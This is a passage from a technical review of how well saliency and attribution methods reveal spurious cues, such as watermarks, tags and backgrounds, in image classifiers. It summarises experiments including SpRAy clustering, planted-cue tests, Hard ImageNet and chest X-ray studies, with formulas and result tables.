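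The analysis starts by computing an LRP map for every image of a class, and often shrinks the maps to save time. It then compares them in pairs. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two maps, written as lists of scores, a common measure of their similarity is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge, with $\sigma$ setting how quickly it falls. SpRAy usually keeps only the strong links by setting the similarity to zero unless one map is among the other's nearest neighbours.

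The next step turns these links into coordinates. Let $W$ be the table of similarities and $D$ a diagonal table that holds each map's total similarity to the others. SpRAy computes

$$L = I - D^{-1} W$$

and takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose there are four maps, two that highlight a horse and two that highlight a tag. Each map has a similarity of 1 to its partner and 0 to the other pair (self-similarity is left out). The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros mean that there are two separate groups, and their eigenvectors can be written as $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Reading across them gives both horse maps the coordinates $(1,0)$ and both tag maps $(0,1)$.

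Real groups overlap, so the small eigenvalues are not exactly zero, and the analyst looks for a large jump between them and the rest. A clustering algorithm then groups the maps by their coordinates, or the analyst plots them and looks for clusters. Finally, a person examines some maps from each group and decides what that group's maps have in common.

For the older horse classifier, this produced four groups. The maps in one group highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two highlighted the source tag, with upright and wide pictures in separate groups because the tag's position depends on the picture's shape.

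SpRAy also found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through the deep network's maps by eye. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had much more trouble with the method. They used it to label whether each image in a dataset contained a known spurious cue, because many techniques for correcting a network need such labels. They tested five cues. Except for the follicle images, each dataset had 1,000 images, only 10 of them from the rarest combination of class and cue. The table gives the share of correct labels in the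 worst and best of the four combinations for the versions where SpRAy labelled all four.

| Images | Spurious cue | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares, first version | Brightness of the background | 82% | 100% |
| Synthetic squares, second version | Brightness of the background | 98% | 100% |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 20% | 99% |
| Tissue with and without cancer | Colour cast of the hospital | 65% | 100% |
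| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% | 97% |

Delzer and Bender got no usable labels for a fifth task, recognising blond hair when the cue was gender. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20%) had one. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so after trying many settings, the researchers outlined the groups by hand on plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have got the same results.

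The test was harder than the original. The horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The follicle's size and the person's gender are properties of the object itself, so a pixel map would not separate them from legitimate evidence. Delzer and Bender partly avoided this problem by clustering attributions from hidden layers, where properties that overlap in the image can be easier to separate, but the best layer differed between datasets.

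Discovering a cue is also easier than labelling every image that contains it. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures with a black bar across them instead of pictures from the same hospital. This was a failure for Delzer and Bender's purpose, but the bar appeared in only one class, so the network may well have used it, and finding it would have helped someone searching for unknown cues. The study therefore casts more doubt on SpRAy as an automatic labeller than as an aid to someone willing to check each suspected cue by editing images.

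A map can also reveal only part of a background cue. In the face images, the LRP maps clearly highlighted the watermark, and their signs showed that a bold watermark counted towards "smiling" and against "not smiling". But a viewer would have to compare several faces to realise that the network used the watermark's opacity rather than its presence.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Measuring how often saliency maps miss a background cue requires a network known to use one, since success stories do not show the misses. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed photographs of birds on sky backgrounds and dogs on bamboo forest backgrounds, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on the backgrounds without animals, it gave the expected answer 97% of the time, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

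They compared the maps from 15 methods with two ground-truth masks. The strict mask gives all the credit to the background, spread evenly, and none to the animal. The relaxed mask starts from the strict one and weights it by the attribution map of the same background without an animal:

$$G_{\text{relaxed}} = G_{\text{strict}} \odot M(\text{background alone})$$

This allows for the likelihood that some parts of a bamboo forest matter more than others. The comparison used structural similarity, which measures how well two pictures agree in local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if they are identical. The table gives averages over 190 images for some of the methods. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image instead of averaging it.

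| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed mask. Maps of random noise scored almost zero, so the agreement is not due to chance. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify the spurious background.

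However, the relaxed mask is a lenient standard because it also comes from attributions. A high score means that a map of the background barely changes when an animal appears in front of it. A method that ignored the network and drew the edges in the picture would score well, since the bamboo has the same edges with or without a dog. Guided Backpropagation, which largely reproduces its input, scored 0.82, almost the same as the plain gradient. VarGrad had the highest score on the relaxed mask and nearly the lowest on the strict one, so the choice of mask can reverse a method's ranking. The strict mask is also flawed, since it penalises any map made of scattered points rather than an evenly coloured area.

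Zhou, Booth and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021: the network could have learned to recognise the animals as well as the backgrounds, because every bird in the training images had sky behind it and every dog had bamboo. Its 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that it can classify images from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animal. If it uses both, a map that highlights some of the dog is right and the strict mask is wrong.

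The objection is sound, but a more modest conclusion still holds. The background certainly influenced this network, so the maps were right to give it some weight. It is still unknown whether they gave it the right amount. A test with conflicting cues would help. If the network classified a bird in front of bamboo as a dog, the background would evidently outweigh the bird. Zhou and colleagues instead reassigned the labels so that the image's original content no longer predicted them.

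The experiment also does not show how the maps would look for a network that had learned to ignore the background. It is therefore evidence that maps can include a background cue, but weaker evidence that a highlighted background means the network relies on one. A user study in the same paper found that people can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct map.

### Overlap with the object

Ordinary photographs contain no planted cue, but researchers can still measure how much of a saliency map lies on the object. Saliency alignment is the overlap between the map and the object's outline, usually expressed as intersection over union (IoU). Low alignment should suggest that a model relies on the background. Researchers can compare this measure with more direct tests using two datasets from 2022.

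RIVAL10 contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, kept the part of each Grad-CAM map above half its maximum and measured its overlap with the outline. They also added random noise to the object alone and then to the background alone, and recorded the model's accuracy each time. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ are the two accuracies and $\bar{a}$ is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

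$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

A model that is 80% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object scores $0.2 / 0.6$, or about 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average accuracy, which makes it fairer to compare models that tolerate noise to different degrees. A negative score means that noise in the background reduces accuracy more than noise in the object.

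Models differed greatly in the noise test, but their average saliency alignment was similar. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, far below that of ordinary ResNets. This complicates using adversarial training to get cleaner maps. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, adversarial training stopped gradients from highlighting an uninformative block, but here it apparently made networks more dependent on the background.

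Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets were again among the models that lost the most accuracy, while vision transformers were robust to the change. Two quite different interventions therefore point to a difference between models that average alignment did not show.

IoU is a poor measure of this because it penalises maps that mark only part of the object. Thresholding the map at half its maximum also discards weaker scores, so the measurement may miss a background that contributes a little everywhere.

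Alignment was more useful for finding individual images. Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how far the average score on the object exceeded the average score on the background. In the lowest-ranked photographs, the maps highlighted recognisable cues, including water and coastlines for ships, and branches and bird feeders for birds. Background noise also often did more harm than noise on the object in these classes, so the two tests agreed on them even though they disagreed about models.

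Moayeri, Singla and Feizi built *Hard ImageNet* from 15 ImageNet classes with unusually strong background cues, including ski, hockey puck, balance beam and the space bar of a keyboard. They chose these classes because people in an earlier study had judged all five of a network's most important features for each class to be spurious. They made the same measurements as for RIVAL10 and added a test in which they removed the object by greying out its pixels, greying out its whole bounding box, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture.

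A small vision transformer still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time under all three treatments, despite having 1,000 possible classes. This rate was several times higher than for the RIVAL10 images. Relative foreground sensitivity was much lower, and often negative. Saliency alignment was lower for every model, and the maps for poorly aligned images highlighted gymnasts for the balance beam, hockey sticks and ice for the puck, and letter keys for the space bar.

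All three measures agree here, but alignment would probably be low even if the networks had relied on the right region, because the objects in Hard ImageNet are much smaller than those in RIVAL10. On a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, a single active cell leaves about 630 pixels above half the maximum, so a 10 by 10 pixel object could reach an IoU of at most 0.16, even with the highlight centred on it. The removal test doesn't have this limit, and it shows that the background is often sufficient, but not how much the model uses the object when it is present.

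### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Vision transformers can avoid the side effects of covering part of an image with grey because they turn each patch into a separate token and can process an image with some tokens missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) used this property to search ImageNet for background cues.

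Their model divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches. They remove one token at a time and record the change in the probability of the correct class:

$$\Delta_k = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{-k})$$

They then compare the patches inside the object's bounding box with those outside. One ratio uses the highest score in each area and the other uses the average:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}, \qquad T_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\text{mean}_{k \in \text{out}}\, \Delta_k}{\text{mean}_{k \in \text{in}}\, \Delta_k}$$

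A ratio above 1 means the background had more influence by that measure. The table compares three models with the same architecture. One was trained on labelled images, and the other two were trained with DINO and MAE, which use mainly unlabelled images. "All correct" refers to 26,317 images that every model classified correctly, and "some wrong" to 12,458 that at least one model got wrong. Kang and colleagues excluded images in which the box covered more than 160 patches.

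| Training | $T_{\max}$, all correct | $T_{\max}$, some wrong | $T_{\text{avg}}$, all correct | $T_{\text{avg}}$, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the background by either ratio. Kang and colleagues also conclude that models use the background more in images they find difficult. The highest scores support this, but the averages suggest the opposite for two of the three models. Even the difference in the highest scores comes mainly from small objects. For objects that covered more than 80 patches, the same two models had lower $T_{\max}$ on difficult images than on easy ones.

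Small objects raise $T_{\max}$ even without spurious cues. If an object covers 10 patches, the ratio compares the highest of 186 scores outside the box with the highest of 10 inside it, so the outside maximum tends to be higher by chance. Among correctly classified images, the space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball had the three highest class averages of $T_{\max}$ for all three models. The removal tests in Hard ImageNet support the result for the space bar and the puck, but object size may still explain part of their high ratios.

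The method, which removes one patch at a time, probably works best on compact cues. It found photographs in which the patches under a watermark had more influence than the object. Large, uniform backgrounds are harder to detect. If sky fills 100 patches and any one of them is enough to suggest a bird, removing a single patch changes nothing, so every sky patch scores zero. The method could therefore almost entirely miss the sky and bamboo backgrounds studied by Adebayo and colleagues.

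Kang and colleagues compared their scores with Grad-CAM by masking the patches that each method ranked highest. For the model trained with labels, masking the top 20 patches lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.20 with their ranking and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM's. The test favours their method because their ranking also comes from removing patches and measuring that probability. If the ranking and the test removed patches in the same way, their method would win by definition when only one patch was masked. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the ratios on images where the spurious cue is known.

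### When the background is fair evidence

The background can be legitimate evidence for a classifier. Water makes a sea lion more likely, for example, and helps identify a blurry grey shape in the sea. Such a cue is spurious only to the extent that its association with the class is irrelevant to the task or will fail where the model is used, and a saliency map cannot show whether either is true.

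Context matters most when the object provides little information. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. When the object occupied a quarter of the image, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 66% accurate on the original background and 47% accurate on a background from another photograph. When the object occupied one sixteenth of the image, accuracy fell from 39% to 9%. The pasted boxes look unnatural, which probably explains some of the errors on both backgrounds, but a misleading background clearly reduced accuracy by a larger proportion when the object was smaller.

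Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested whether attention to the background indicates a poor classifier. They rendered images of 82 German traffic signs. In one training set, each sign appeared where the traffic code makes it most likely, with wild animal warnings in the countryside, for example, and warnings about children in towns. In another, the surroundings were random. Each set had three versions, one with the camera facing the sign directly and two with medium or large variation in its angle.

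They trained three networks on each of the six sets and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. They tested all the networks on the same images, which showed signs in their usual surroundings. The table gives the results for training images taken from the front.

| Network | SHAP, random surroundings | SHAP, usual surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, usual surroundings |
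|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Training on signs in their usual surroundings shifted saliency away from the sign in 15 of the 18 comparisons across both methods and all camera settings. The effect was small, at most 0.03 with SHAP. A single map or average would be of little use for detecting it, since even a network trained with random surroundings had about a third of its SHAP attribution outside the sign. The choice of network or saliency method made a larger difference than the correlation did. Camera angle had no consistent effect.

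The shape of the signs mattered more. Networks trained on only round, only triangular or only rectangular signs had 0.03 to 0.08 more of their SHAP attribution on the sign than networks trained on all the shapes. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that recognising a sign's outline requires comparing the sign with its background, which would be a legitimate use of pixels beyond its edge. However, the comparison between networks doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the specialised networks also distinguished only 25 classes instead of 82.

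Using the surroundings slightly raised accuracy when they were typical of the sign and slightly lowered it when they were random. After training on frontal images with the usual surroundings, ConvNeXt-Small classified 99.89% of signs correctly in such surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. After training with random surroundings, the figures were 99.88% and 99.83%. The signs were so easy to read that the network could classify them with little help from the background, which could at best separate town signs from country signs. The background might have more influence in a harder task, with distant or partly covered signs, and the network might then be more likely to misread a wild-animal warning in the middle of a town.

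## Tests with planted cues

Experimenters can test saliency maps by planting a spurious cue. They add a mark, such as a watermark, to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and check whether the saliency maps reveal it.

Researchers need to confirm that a network uses a planted cue before they fault a saliency map for missing it. If every X-ray from a cancer centre has a timestamp in the corner, a network could learn to use the timestamp, but it could also ignore it and rely on visible tumours. A map that leaves the timestamp dark would then be correct.

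### Forcing a network to use the cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They took images from two classes, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A network that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. They then added the cue to every image whose new label was positive and to no others.

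The cue is now the only thing that separates the classes, and a network with high accuracy must be using it. In the experiments, each test set had 200 images. The probability that a network with no access to the cue gets at least 95% of them right by luck is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\, 2^{-200} \approx 10^{-44}$$

The earlier experiment on birds and dogs lacked this guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks from scratch on photographs of similar bird species, with 1,000 training images of each. They planted five kinds of cue, each in several strengths, to imitate accidents of data collection.

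| Cue | Where it appears | Faintest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Outside a central circle | 2-pixel blur | 10-pixel blur |
| Dimming | Inside a central circle | 0.1 of the brightness range | 0.3 of the range |
| Hue shift | Vertical stripe | 0.05 of the hue range | 0.25 of the range |
| Random pixels | Vertical stripe | 2% of the stripe's pixels | 10% of the pixels |
| Watermark ("IMG" and four random digits) | Random place in a fixed rectangle | 7-pixel letters | 15-pixel letters |

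To grade a map, they calculate the share of its attribution that falls in the region $F$ where the cue can appear. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and the image has $D$ pixels,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Attribution to the watermark's region counts as correct even in images without the watermark, because its absence is evidence for the negative class and the network's output may legitimately depend on those pixels. A perfect map should score close to 100%. A random map scores about the share of the image that the region covers, so a score is hard to interpret without the region's area.

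### How much attribution reached the cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70% of which exceeded 95% accuracy. They made saliency maps for these networks with input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. No method consistently came close to 100%, and SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of cue.

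The maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts the negative class by default unless it detects a watermark. A method such as LIME can also hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one. The maps may therefore be misleading about negative predictions in particular.

As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must be relying more on the cue, so the cue's share of the saliency map should rise. SHAP showed this rise clearly for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and cue. Making the cue stronger also had no consistent effect, except for SHAP with watermarks.

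In another experiment, the researchers raised $r$ so that the birds became useful too. The cue should then get less credit, and the Shapley rule gives a limit on how much less. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the cue and 0.5 with no information. Let $a$ be its accuracy from the original photograph alone, which is at most $r$. Averaging over the two orders in which the cue and the photograph can be added, the cue's share of the total gain is

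$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a)\right]}{0.5} = 1.5 - a \;\ge\; 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.8$, for example, the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as $r$ rose, and the gradient stayed near the predicted range for images that contained the watermark. The other cues showed no such pattern, even with SHAP. SHAP's results need not match the calculation exactly, because the calculation divides up a network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up its score on one image.

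The target of 100% is also too strict for some cues. To tell whether the centre of a photograph is dimmed, a network can compare it with the edge. Suppose the score is the brightness of the edge minus the brightness of the centre. However bright the scene was, the score is zero for an evenly lit photograph and positive for a dimmed one. The gradient is $+1$ at the edge and $-1$ at the centre, so with regions of equal size, half the attribution belongs outside the cue. Statisticians call a feature like the edge, which predicts nothing by itself but helps the network tell whether the centre is dimmed, a suppressor. White letters need less comparison with their surroundings, which may be one reason the watermark gave the clearest results.

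Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a saliency method before relying on it, by training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights that feature.

### Known and unknown cues

A dry run tests a cue that the developer has thought of. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the person inspecting the maps has no particular cue in mind. In its example, an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis and does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag.

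They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each case, they added one of three cues to a single class: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They did not randomise the labels. Instead, they tested each trained network with images that lacked the cue and that it did not assign to the cue's class $j$. The spurious score is the share of these images that move to class $j$ when the cue is added:

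$$P\big(\text{prediction with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without cue} \neq j\big)$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and one that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. This setting is more realistic than coin-toss labels because the network can also learn the real task. However, it gives less certainty about the correct map, since a high score shows only that the cue can override the rest of the image, which the network may still use.

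The researchers then compared maps in three ways.

| Measure | Map being judged | Compared with | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Relying network, image with the cue | A mask of the cue alone | High |
| Unknown cue | Relying network, image without the cue | Normal network's map of the same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the cue | Relying network's map of the same image | Low |

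All three use structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The next table gives some of the results.

| Task and cue | Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, tag | Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Bone age, tag | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
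| Bone age, tag | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Bone age, blur | Input gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bone age, blur | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Bone age, blur | Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Dog breeds, tag | Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Dog breeds, tag | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Dog breeds, tag | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

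The known-cue scores for the tag are moderate to high. If someone already suspects the tag, chooses an image that contains it and asks for the map of the right class, the tag will probably stand out. The results for stripes are similar.

### Three ways a map can fail

An engineer who has never thought about tags may inspect only images without one. On such images, the Guided Backpropagation map of a bone-age network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.75 to the map of a normal network, so it would not raise suspicion.

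The gradient and Integrated Gradients maps differed more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.42 for the tag. But gradient maps are noisy, and the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, even though the rule of thumb treats such a difference as encouraging. The measure doesn't include a comparison between normal networks, and it doesn't show whether a viewer could tell which map came from the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods gave a reliable warning, and a study with 200 people suggested the same.

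**The cue is faint.** The networks trained with a blurred background relied heavily on the blur, by the same standard of 0.85, yet the known-cue scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks, so knowing about the blur helped little. The measure may account for part of the drop, because the mask for a blurred background is a large, even area, which a map made of scattered points cannot match. Even with a better measure, though, the viewer would have no distinct mark to notice, and the same is true of a photograph's compression history.

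**The network ignores the cue.** A highlighted tag is useful evidence only if saliency maps don't highlight the tag when the network ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' maps with the mask of the tag, which tests this directly.

| Task | Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
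| Bone age | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee arthritis | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The gap between the networks was clear on the bone-age task but nearly disappeared on the dog photographs. There, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would therefore have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

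### Watermarks that stand out anyway

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms with a control that most planted-cue tests lack. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it could not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

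As expected, the networks trained with the misleading watermark learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. For these networks, the probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when half of the test images of each species had watermarks. It stayed at 0.89 for networks trained on the balanced version.

They then took test images with and without the watermark and divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Without the watermark, this ratio was about 1. With it, the ratio was about 2, whichever version the network had trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from networks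 that had never seen a watermark in training.

The five methods were Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Another experiment suggests that brightness also affects attribution. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and retrained the networks. The pictures were the same and accuracy was similar, but one version of LRP and the gradient-based SHAP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. The white letters now had values near zero, so this is the black-ball problem in reverse.

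Some of the apparent false alarms may be accurate. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark evidently disturbed them, and a map that marks it isn't wrong. Networks trained on the balanced version may use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that "correcting" such a network could make it worse. They also took absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. If the signs were kept, a watermark that counts towards "dog" in every image might look different from one that only disturbs the network.

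Even so, viewers ordinarily use these maps to check whether a network has learned a shortcut, and the maps barely distinguished networks that had learned one from networks that had not. The test covered only one type of network and no methods that hide parts of the image, so the result may not apply to LIME or occlusion.

Clark and colleagues extend their doubts to the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in horse photographs, but that case has better support because edited images confirmed that the tag mattered. Their warning is more relevant to the planted-cue experiments. A tag in crisp letters attracts attribution whether or not the network uses it, so a high known-cue score may partly reflect how conspicuous the tag is.

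### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For a small task with a planted stripe, they constructed an ideal saliency method and one that returned random noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure and the random maps 0.965. The two methods also had almost the same unknown-cue and false-alarm scores.

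This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.001. The scale of the maps is a likely explanation. For two patches with averages $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, structural similarity is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

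where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Two unrelated patterns have a covariance of zero, so the second factor becomes $C_2 / (\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)$. With the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.005. If both maps are much fainter, with a standard deviation of 0.005, it is 0.95, although the patterns are just as unrelated. The random maps therefore don't prove that the original scores are meaningless, but they show that the scores need a random baseline for each experiment.

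Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the similarity measure with a trained classifier. For each cue, they train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't. They make maps with 70 networks of each kind and train the classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network it came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance. The random maps scored 0.51 and the ideal ones 0.82.

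The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients on two sets of simple synthetic images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solids). The last two columns cover only images without the cue.

| Images and cue | All images | Cue's class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
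| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Solids, square in the corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solids, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Solids, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Even when the cue was absent, the classifier often detected that a network relied on it. For the rendered solids, it was almost never wrong. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps contain a good deal of information about unknown cues, and that people cannot see much of this information.

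The results show that the maps differ, but the cue is "unknown" only in a weaker sense here, because the classifier learned from the maps of 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on it. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such labelled set, and the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier trained to detect reliance on stripes would also detect reliance on a square.

It is also unclear what the classifier detected. The ideal method was defined to give the same map for both kinds of network when an image belonged to another class and lacked the cue, so with those maps the classifier could only guess. With real maps of the solids, it was right almost every time. It must have detected some other trace of how the networks were trained rather than a highlighted cue.

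Comparing maps between networks may still be a practical way to use this hidden information. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The team compared maps from these networks with maps from networks that predict sex or race, and took the alignment as evidence that the disease networks used demographic shortcuts. This method doesn't require anyone to see the cue in the scan, but researchers must choose which attributes to compare.

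Another alternative to structural similarity is to use the map to repair an image. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, plant a trigger that makes a network predict a chosen class. They then replace the highest-scoring pixels in an image containing the trigger with pixels from the clean version. If the map is good, a few replacements should restore the original prediction. This tests whether the marked pixels control the output, so an edge detector scores well only if the edges it marks belong to the trigger. The test still requires a known trigger and an image that contains it.

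### Better results on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion using chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart, adding one of three artefacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The artefacts were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, and a slanting strip that hid the lower part of the image.

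They compared Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and a method that edits the X-ray towards the opposite diagnosis, all applied to a ResNet-50. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and computes its diagnosis from that map. If $C$ is the set of pixels the artefact changed and $T$ is the top 10% of pixels in the map, the main measure is

$$\text{Confounder sensitivity} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

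A random map scores 0.1 on average. The measure does not penalise a map for also marking the heart, which seems fair, since the network may use both. But the score depends on the artefact's size, and a map can score at most 0.5 when the artefact covers a fifth of the picture. A second measure is whether the map changes when the artefact is added.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP was excellent with the tag and weaker with the vertical lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of its regions while a long thin line does not. In the examples with lines, only Attri-Net marked them in a way a person could interpret. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the artefact. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network and consider both SHAP and Attri-Net suitable for finding spurious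 cues.

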